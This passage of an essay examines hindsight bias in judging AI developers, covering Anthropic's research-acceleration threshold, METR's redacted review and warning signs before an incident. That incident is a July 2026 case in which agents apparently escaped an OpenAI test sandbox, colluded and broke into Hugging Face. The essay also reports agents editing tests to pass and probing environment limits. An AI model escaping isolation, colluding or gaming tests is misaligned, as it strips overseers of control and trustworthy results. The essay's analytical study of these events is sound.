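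| Not yet | Anthropic did not rely on what it had observed from current models | The policy accepts an expected doubling |

October 2025 is a reasonable date for when progress sped up, but a poor one for when Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The end of October 2026 is a better date for the crossing. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, relied on METR's study to judge that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It remains uncrossed only if crossing requires an observed doubling, which is a stricter test than the one Anthropic wrote.

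The difficult choice is between July and November. On a literal reading, the threshold is met only once Anthropic "determines" that a condition holds, but that would let a company postpone a crossing by delaying its determination. If the threshold is instead met as soon as the company expects a doubling, the date depends on when its leaders began to expect one, which may have been months before they announced it.

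The August report is vulnerable on this point because Anthropic defended its negative answer by saying that AI had not yet doubled the pace, which addresses only what it had observed. A critic could ask whether Anthropic also expected to reach 2 soon, since its estimate was just under 2 and models were still improving. Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was probably too high, and that a fast pace need not keep getting faster. The policy doesn't help settle this because it sets no time limit on the expectation, so a company that expects a doubling next month and one that expects it in 2030 could each claim or deny having met the threshold.

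August is therefore the earliest that the published evidence supports a complaint that Anthropic was slow to declare. By then Anthropic had the private estimate and had written that exceeding 2 was plausible. The complaint is not conclusive, because the people who knew most leaned toward the opposite view, but it does not rely on anything Anthropic learned later.

### Two readers in 2028

Suppose two people read these documents in 2028. In the first reader's world, AI systems built largely by other AI systems caused a disaster in 2027. In the second reader's world, progress slowed and there was no disaster. No experiment has tested how people in either position would judge Anthropic, so what follows is reasoning from studies of other topics.

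The first reader will probably think that 1.97 was really 2 and that Anthropic avoided saying so. METR's "plausible" will look like a clear warning, and the researchers who leaned towards saying the threshold had not been crossed will seem complacent. The rewording on July 8, a week before the August report's cut-off date, will look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. The second reader will conclude that the threshold was not crossed because 1.97 is less than 2. The estimate of 1.4 will seem the most realistic, and the November determination will look like a false alarm, or like advertising by a company about to sell shares. Fischhoff's students did something similar when they rated the same fact about British officers as important or unimportant depending on who they thought had won.

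Hindsight bias of ordinary size could reverse a verdict here. Suppose a careful person with the private report in August 2026 would have put the chance that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold at 35%. If knowing about the disaster raised the odds as much as knowing an outcome did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the first reader would put that chance at about 51%, turning "probably not" into "probably" with no new evidence about July. The second reader's error may be smaller, because Fischhoff and Beyth found the clearest distortion for events that people believed had happened.

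Some revision would be legitimate. If investigators traced the disaster to runaway acceleration, that would be evidence that the process was under way in 2026, though not that anyone could have measured it by July. If thieves caused the disaster with a stolen model, it would provide almost no evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress.

The second reader also has to be careful, because a slowdown in 2027 would not show that Anthropic was wrong to declare the threshold met in 2026. Anthropic declared that it expected faster progress, and a reasonable expectation can turn out to be mistaken. To judge whether this one was reasonable, the reader would need the forecasts behind it.

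Both readers could agree about the public version of the August report. Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below 2, but told METR that it might well be above 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and someone comparing the two texts on the day of publication could have made the same criticism without knowing what happened in 2027.

### What the redactions hide

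Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

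According to Zinner, the missing material includes forecasts of how future models will score. These matter most for the November determination, which depends on expectations. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI now drives most of the speed-up. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the expected doubling or the main evidence that AI is behind the speed-up.

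Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing a document that explains how a company doubled its pace could help rivals do the same, spreading the acceleration that the threshold is meant to guard against. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive shaped a particular redaction. Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, either. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

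The February report had a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and the staff survey, none of which outsiders could see in full. Some employees can check such claims. Anthropic's policy requires it to share the full text of each risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read it.

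Anthropic has promised further reports on what meeting the threshold implies, but it is unclear whether the November determination obliges it to let outsiders review them. The policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports only when they cover a model over the research threshold. Anthropic concluded that the company met the threshold because of models it expects to build, but that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, so it could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement.

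## Whether the warning signs were visible

People who search old documents after a disaster nearly always find warnings in them. Whether a warning should have alarmed anyone depends on how often the same warning appeared when no disaster followed, but few people go back to read the documents from those cases.

### Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and officials in Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. It seemed incredible that a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. For decades people argued over whether commanders had been criminally negligent or President Roosevelt had secretly wanted the attack.

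In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) explained why the attack came as a surprise by distinguishing signals, evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Officials in 1941 also had evidence of coming attacks on the Soviet Union, Thailand, Malaya and the Philippines. On November 27 Washington told its Pacific commanders to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days, but the possible targets it named were all in Southeast Asia. The army in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so it parked its aircraft close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

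In September Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. Anyone who knows about the attack will read this as preparation for bombing. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, such as Manila and Seattle, and some of the Americans who read the message thought it was just a way to keep reports short. The Honolulu request was unusually detailed, which gave them some reason to look harder at it, but much less reason to pick it out as the message that mattered most.

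In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling listed other causes of surprise (quoted by the consultancy SKMurphy, 2018). They include everyone assuming that somebody else is taking care of the problem, and people hesitating to act until they are certain the crisis has come, "which is usually too late".

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) argue in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* that at least one signal was stronger than people realised. In late 1941 American listeners lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, whose radios had gone silent. Naval intelligence officers supposed that the carriers were near Japan, as they had been during similar silences earlier that year. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied Bayes' rule and found that the silence itself carried considerable information. They still put the probability of any particular attack fairly low, but argue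 that commanders could have used even a low probability because the consequences would have been so bad. This is a good argument about how to treat warnings, but Blum and Paté-Cornell knew in hindsight which silence to analyse, an advantage the officers didn't have.

### Hit rates and false alarms

A warning sign's hit rate is the share of harmful releases it precedes, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless releases it precedes. Suppose 2% of model releases lead to serious harm, and a certain sign precedes 90% of the harmful releases and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 releases, we would expect the sign to precede 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 294 of the 980 harmless ones.

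| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appeared | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Sign did not appear | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 312 releases with the sign, 18 (about 6%) led to harm. The sign is three times as common in harmful releases as in harmless ones, so it triples the odds of harm, but those odds were low to begin with. The sign would make harm more likely than not only if it appeared in fewer than about 2% of harmless releases.

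An inquiry starts with one of the 20 harmful releases. Investigators find the sign there, and if they check the other 19, they find it in nearly all of them. The sign looks 90% reliable to them because nobody holds inquiries into the 294 releases where it appeared and no harm followed. Knowing the outcome may also make the sign seem more important than it did before, as happened with the officers' setbacks in Fischhoff's experiment.

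Under Hand's formula, ignoring the sign could be negligent even if the chance of catastrophe was only 6%, but it would be a mistake to think the sign made the catastrophe obvious.

Investigators also tend to report a list of signs. Suppose each of twenty possible signs appears independently in 30% of harmless releases. Harmless releases will then show six signs on average, and fewer than one in a thousand will show none. Investigators who found six signs before a disaster could have found as many before an ordinary release, even though their report would sound damning. The list would mean more if somebody had written down the twenty signs in advance and counted how many appeared in each release.

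### An alarm that may never sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that no agreed alarm will sound before artificial general intelligence arrives. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Each student presumably tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so they all saw calm faces.

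Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expects the signs of approaching AGI to be like the smoke, which somebody can always explain away. He therefore thinks that people who wait for everyone to agree that the danger is near will never act in time.

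In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky argues that we can see signs that both breakthroughs were close because hindsight shows us which signs to notice and what each one meant, which people at the time did not know. An expert who says "fifty years" often means only that she can't see how to do it, and she may feel the same way whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. If so, experts say "fifty years" about as often when a breakthrough is near as when it is distant, and the remark is almost useless as evidence of either.

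He also doubted that the confident forecasts of his own time had much basis. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. In a survey led by Katja Grace, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others were asked a nearly equivalent question, about the full automation of every occupation, and gave 121 years.

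One objection is that Yudkowsky chose his examples after the fact. He quotes two people who failed to foresee flight and fission, both of which arrived. Other people saw fission coming. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and by October the government had a committee studying the question. The experts disagreed and no alarm sounded, which supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, but the signs were visible enough for some people to act on.

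The lack of a clear warning makes it harder to act, but it doesn't excuse everyone who waited for one. Governments sometimes act on inconclusive signs. In 1987 they agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists were still debating what had caused the hole over Antarctica.

An alarm may now have sounded. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander suggests that the letter made it common knowledge among everyone at those companies that their bosses accepted support for a slowdown. Yudkowsky had described creating common knowledge as the function of a fire alarm. Two members of Congress introduced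 an AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them cited the attack. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, which covers the bill, is subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm".

Others saw less change. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says society is "still mostly not waking up to any of this". Even if the attack did alert people, it did so only after agents had broken into another company, so it doesn't help in deciding what people should have noticed earlier.

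### Misses that felt avoidable

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes about AI risk, was more hopeful about foresight in a 2024 post. He listed developments he had missed but felt he could have foreseen with a little more effort. During the Covid pandemic, he overestimated how much lockdowns would make countries' results differ, because he forgot that people who read about crowded hospitals stay at home even without a lockdown. He also failed to foresee that a product like ChatGPT would suddenly make the public take AI seriously.

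Gloor admitted that this feeling might just be hindsight bias, but he also identified a specific mistake. He had forecast one number carefully and assumed the rest of the world would stay the same. A future in which hospitals overflow and restaurants stay full is implausible, and he could have noticed that without knowing how the pandemic went. On AI, he thought it would have been unfair to expect anyone to describe something like ChatGPT before GPT-2 came out in 2019, but that it became foreseeable as a possibility sometime between GPT-2 and the period after GPT-3.

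Another of Gloor's examples shows why people need to check such claims against old documents. Early writers on AI risk had worried about whether a powerful AI could escape from a sealed computer. Gloor wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had pointed out that companies might simply connect such systems to the internet for profit. Kaj Sotala replied that he had done so in print in 2015 and 2018, and quoted the passages. A reader joked that Sotala had hidden the warning in chapter 22 of a book. The warning was public, but even people who followed the subject closely hadn't seen it.

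In 2024, Gloor drew the lesson that sealing AI in a box might prove irrelevant. Two years later, the most serious incident yet involved agents escaping from a box, which shows that even a reasonable lesson from one surprise can leave people less prepared for the next.

### Warnings that came to nothing

People who warned about earlier AI models are often accused of crying wolf because companies released the models and no catastrophe followed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander responds with the example of a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams and seems wrong each time, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned only that a given dose might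 kill, and the risk rose with every increase.

A harmless outcome should count more against a warner the higher the probability of disaster she gave. Suppose she says each step carries a 2% chance of disaster, and we start out thinking it equally likely that she is right and that there is no risk. After three safe steps, the probability that she is right should fall only from 50% to 48.5%, because three safe steps were 94% likely even if she was right. It would take about 34 safe steps to halve the odds that she is right. If she had said 90% for each step, three safe steps would cut those odds a thousandfold.

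By this reasoning, a sceptic who looks only at quiet years will find that the alarms were always false, just as an inquiry that looks only at disasters will find that the signs were always there. Both need to compare how often warnings appeared before disasters with how often they appeared when no disaster followed.

Alexander applies the argument only to dangers that grow over time, as the danger of a drug grows with the dose. He would stop trusting someone who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, because nothing makes that more likely each time. A warning that doesn't include a probability also can't be proved wrong. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it did not say how likely serious misuse was. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Without a stated probability, that outcome can't settle whether the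 original warning was a mistake or a sensible response to a 5% risk.

A warning may also be the reason an outcome was harmless. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the fault that people feared would make computers fail on January 1, 2000, but many people remember that fear as a panic over nothing. Critics also often mistake calls for rules on models above a certain level of computing power for predictions that those models will cause a disaster.

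### What people had said before July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a test environment where OpenAI meant to isolate them. METR (2026) investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research and found that the agents had coordinated the attack among themselves without permission.

By the end of July, people disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published an article stating that "nobody predicted this specific behavior, and nobody could have". Alexander called the attack "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read about AI risk. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* that some people found it unsurprising simply because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for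 the test. All of them already knew what had happened, so statements from before July are better evidence of whether the warning signs were visible.

Some of those statements were fairly specific. On July 1 an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on how the company isolates its agents. He said that attacks could be unintentional, because models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and seize control of the machine they were running on. The Stack, a technology news site, called this "almost exactly" what then happened. That slightly overstates the match, because Bhardwaj was explaining a defence that he thought made escape much harder, and according to OpenAI the weakness was elsewhere.

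METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the best of the early warnings. After examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to change substantially "in the coming months" and repeated the forecast in a June progress report (METR, 2026). According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also warned of "collusion". The July attack fits these warnings fairly well, though the agents were in tests that people had started.

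The title of *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), overstates what IST's earlier work shows. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises about losing control of an AI at a leading company and concluded that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published a scale of warning levels, on which it later placed the July attack at Level 2. These are real dated warnings, and the scale is especially useful because IST wrote it before the attack. But people run exercises about many things they merely think possible, so the warnings show that IST took the danger seriously, not that it knew what would happen.

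Other warnings were vague, including one from OpenAI in December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose "high" cybersecurity risk* (2025) describes it as a warning about attacks on well-defended systems, and a reader would most likely have pictured criminals using the models for such attacks. General warnings that AI could escape human control had circulated for years. They were correct about the kind of danger but gave no one a reason to check a particular test in a particular month.

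METR's May report was also partly reassuring. According to Secure AI Now's summary, agents lacked the judgment and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going against a serious investigation. Cotra wrote in her forecasts for 2026 that probably nothing too extreme would happen by the end of the year, and she gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control. She was thinking of much larger events than the July attack, so the attack doesn't prove her wrong, but her forecasts would not have led anyone to expect it.

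OpenAI's December statement covered attacks on other organisations' systems, but not models starting them unprompted. Bhardwaj and METR described agents acting without permission, but mainly inside the company that ran them. Someone who combined the two ideas could have predicted the July attack in outline. Combining them seems easy now, but hindsight produces that sort of impression.

People had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", according to OODA Loop's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. Earlier tests had shown that models could escape and attempt real damage. Staff in testing and security were reportedly unsurprised by the attack but "freaked out". If the warning was that clear, it is the most important one. But the sources were unnamed and spoke after the attack, so they may have overestimated how much they had expected it,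 as the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study did. A written warning from before the attack, such as an email from June, would settle the matter.

The date a warning became public can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reported on July 21 that OpenAI had described the same model escaping during other tests. OpenAI had published that description only the day before, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. The escapes may have warned people inside the company, but nobody outside could have learned from them in time.

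Cotra's later reaction helps show how much of the attack was foreseeable. She joined METR's investigation, and in late August she listed five things she had been very wrong about when the investigation began. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, but about 1,200 had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. She had also misjudged their aims and how readily they would help one another. She didn't guess the attack's scale even though she knew it had happened, so it would be harsh to blame anyone for not guessing it in June. Hindsight bias tends to make people forget their surprise, so her admission of surprise is also more credible than a claim to have expected everything. Platformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that if someone had posted the same events as fiction, readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose".

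### When "the signs were there" is a fair finding

A reviewer can fairly conclude that the warning signs were visible if they were specific enough for someone to know what to check, a record shows they existed before the event, and the decision-makers knew about them. The signs must also have been less common in cases where no such event followed.

The strongest candidate for a visible warning sign before the July attack comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent communicating in ways it should not have, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff dealt with the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' improvised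 channel or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that exposed the attack.

In May, the team saw a specific sign, the same kind of behaviour that led to the attack. OpenAI itself gave that date in August, and a message or report written in May would better support it. It is fair to say that OpenAI had the sign but not, on this account, that the leaders saw it and carried on regardless. They might still be at fault for not asking whether anyone had noticed something similar, as a competent team investigating misbehaving agents probably would. Schelling's remark about everyone assuming that somebody else is taking care of a problem seems to fit.

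OpenAI has also published charts in which unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment rise during the training of one model. Nobody had these charts in June, though they now look like a warning that anyone could have read. The company made them after the attack, with monitors that it had improved "using the hindsight of our investigation". The charts don't establish whether OpenAI should have built better monitors earlier.

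The last condition is the hardest to check. According to Cotra, the typical publicly known case from early 2026 was a single agent that edited a test to make it pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. None was nearly as severe as the July attack. A manager who heard in June that an agent had broken a rule could reasonably have thought of those cases and found the news less alarming than it looks now.

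Anthropic's experience shows how hard warning signs can be to find. After the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to IST, it found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Suppose a monitor could catch 90% of such runs and raised a false alarm on only 1% of the others. It would have produced about 1,400 false alarms and five or six real ones, so staff would have had to read about 260 alerts for each real case. That is tedious but possible, and automatic reviewers could do it quickly. The six cases are therefore a reason to expect better monitoring, but they don't show that anyone saw the evidence in April and ignored it.

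To judge OpenAI, we would need to know how often its teams had seen agents break similar rules without serious consequences. If they saw it every week, the observation in May would have looked routine, and the case against the company would be that it had let such behaviour become routine. If they first saw it in May, somebody should have stopped the tests until they understood it.

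## What reduces hindsight bias, and what dated forecasts add

OpenAI's staff can now only recall how strange the agents' behaviour seemed in May, and they know what happened in July. Psychologists have tried several ways to help people who know an outcome judge as if they did not. Some help, but a forecast written beforehand is better evidence than any of them can produce.

### Trials of remedies

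The simplest remedy, telling people about the bias, seems to do little. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, warning jurors about hindsight and asking them to think of other ways events might have gone made practically no difference to their verdicts. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the bias, but probably not its elimination.

Making people explain how things could have turned out differently works better. *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, by Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, reports that several researchers have neutralised the bias this way. In 1988, the psychologist Hal Arkes and his colleagues tried a version of it on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. The researchers told some of them which diagnosis was correct and asked what probabilities they would have given without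 knowing. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they also had to list one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

This fits Fischhoff's explanation of the bias, since having to give a reason for a rejected diagnosis reminds people of facts that the outcome had made seem irrelevant. The flood jurors heard only a general request to think of alternatives, which may be why it reduced their bias so little.

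People may not keep up the habit once nobody is prompting them. Munnich and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. One group read summaries of five psychology studies and learned how one set of participants in each study had performed. They then estimated how the other set had performed and wrote down possible causes before seeing the answer. A second group saw both results at the start and said what they would have estimated. A week later, the researchers tested whether either group made better estimates or considered more causes on new material. In May 2026, Munnich, Guevara and colleagues were still only predicting, in *Counterfactual Thinking and Hindsight Bias In an Undergraduate Research Course*, that a course in research design would reduce the bias, so it is too early to recommend training as a remedy.

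Another approach is to show judges where the original observers looked. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, participants called performers looked at blurred photographs and decided whether each contained a human. Evaluators saw the same photographs unblurred and estimated what proportion of the performers had guessed that a human was there. The evaluators showed hindsight bias, in a pattern surprisingly close to earlier data on historical events. Eye tracking showed that the bias was smaller when an evaluator's gaze resembled the performers'. That might have been a coincidence, so the experimenters also showed evaluators where the performers had looked, and this reduced the bias.

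For an AI incident, the equivalent might be a list of the alerts and logs that staff opened, in order, with the time they spent on each. An investigator who already knows which message mattered goes straight to it, much as an evaluator's eyes presumably go to the human in the photograph. The list would help her see what the staff saw, but she couldn't tell from it whether they should have looked somewhere else. Nobody knows whether a result about photographs carries over to thousands of pages of logs.

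An inquiry can also leave the outcome out of the account it gives to the people judging the case. When Salmen and colleagues let participants reread an account without its last line, their estimates fell almost to the level of people who had never known the outcome. This would be hard to do after a famous attack, but easy after a minor incident that few people outside the company have heard of.

Of these remedies, only Arkes's has been tested on experts. The jurors in the flood study were students, and no trial seems to have used people who evaluate AI models.

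### Why a written forecast is different

All these remedies help people reconstruct the judgment they would have made without knowing the outcome. A forecast written before the outcome already records that judgment, so nobody has to reconstruct it. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure how far their students' remembered answers differed from the original ones only because they had kept the originals.

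METR (2026) provides a small example from AI. On September 23 it recorded its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. METR published these observations in November under their original date and referred readers to its later, better-informed assessment. Anthropic had the chance to edit the text before publication, so some of the wording may be more recent than the September judgment.

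Without a record, even a careful forecaster can't say much about how accurate her past predictions were. Cotra felt that in earlier years she had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated AI's practical usefulness, but she acknowledged that she had not registered clear predictions, "so it's hard to say". When she did register some, in December 2024, she made the opposite errors, overestimating 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimating revenue. She expected leading AI companies' annualized revenue to be about $17 billion by December 2025, but it was about $30.5 billion.

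Because she had not written even one line of reasoning next to her revenue forecast, she later had to guess how she had made the error. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, which did come to about $17 billion. This explanation was tempting because it made her forecast almost exactly right. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the previous year's figure by a growth rate.

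### One forecast, made in January

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. She gave another 20% chance to a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she thought would mean a true horizon of about 40 hours. Cotra later explained that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and that she had raised her median because recent progress might have been faster.

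By March 5 she considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so models were halfway to her median with ten months left. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, tasks that would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though it might not be possible to measure.

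METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with an interval that included everything from 15 to 40 hours, so it is fair to ask whether she overreacted. The table shows what horizons would be ten months later for three starting points and two speeds of progress.

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | If horizons double every seven months | If horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 14 hours | 30 hours |
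| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 32 hours | 68 hours |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 178 hours | 373 hours |

The result is below 24 hours only with the lowest starting point and the slower speed. Her revision was therefore sound, though the guess of more than 100 hours holds only if the starting point is high or progress is faster than in either column.

The January forecast may never be clearly resolved, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR can say with some confidence that the best models' time horizons are above the bottom of Cotra's range, but not whether they are 24, 40 or 100 hours. Cotra anticipated this problem, writing in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours.

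Another of her forecasts is easier to check. She expected the top score on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. With seven weeks of the year left, the top score had risen 20 points, 5 more than she expected for the whole year.

The January forecast was still not a bad one, since it followed the trend, allowed for some acceleration and left a one-in-five chance of a result beyond 40 hours. Anyone who claims in 2028 that week-long tasks were plainly coming at the start of 2026 will have to explain why a specialist who studied the question gave them such a small chance. But a developer could not use the forecast to excuse a decision it made in autumn 2026, because Cotra had publicly abandoned the forecast by March.

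Checking the original text of a forecast also helps. In March, Cotra summarised her upper figure as "around 40 hours" and left out the qualification that METR might be unable to measure it. The omission is small, but a reader who saw only the summary would expect METR to be able to measure that figure.

### Who expected research to speed up?

People who follow the subject closely reacted differently to METR's finding on November 5 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by the results, but was surprised that so many others were. He wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had expected a speed-up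 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Greenblatt's earlier writing mostly supports this. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the situation at the start of April, he guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. He guessed that they made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one of several things progress depends on.

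That was an estimate for April, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 covers the period up to October and includes causes other than AI. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Greenblatt could have been right about April if most of AI's contribution came later. An expectation of at most 1.3 for the year looks too low for Anthropic, though a twelve-month average would also be lower than October's pace.

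He had not dismissed fast progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Other people had published signs of acceleration before November, though they measured different things. In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and they later reported an average of four times for Mythos. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that the gains were this large, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through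 a problem at length before answering, and not to AI doing research.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher could do. This claim is weaker than November's result. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' output speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure for April. Kwa was giving a minimum, so his argument allowed for a larger effect but did not predict one.

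The best support for Mowshowitz comes from Anthropic's own system cards. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in another for a Haiku model. Anyone who had read these had little reason to be astonished by METR's figure of 1.9. The cards are good evidence that the result was foreseeable in October, but not that it was foreseeable in January. Mowshowitz says he had already made his major updates, and he publishes enough that a reader willing to search his writing could find out when.

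Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that people who made major updates after the report must have made a mistake earlier. But a careful estimate can still be wrong. He accepts that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders could not have done in the spring.

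He replies that people inside the companies had long been warning that their private information pointed to short timelines. Those warnings were evidence, and some outsiders probably gave them too little weight. But employees of an AI company also benefit when investors and customers believe that progress is fast, so outsiders had reason to be cautious even if they took the warnings seriously.

### When groups make the forecasts

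One person's forecast can be right or wrong by luck. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, answered the same questions. By mid-2025 the answers to four of the AI questions were known. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth concerned when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold medal by 2025, the specialists had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

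A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' average probability scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' scores 0.95, while somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, and knowledge of the field helped a little. The four questions are less informative than they look, however, because fast progress in AI would produce surprises on all of them together.

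The tournament is strong evidence against anyone who now remembers that informed people expected all this. It also fits the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. But a person who recalls only the surprises could easily conclude that this always happens. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high. In August of that year, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then, but that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster".

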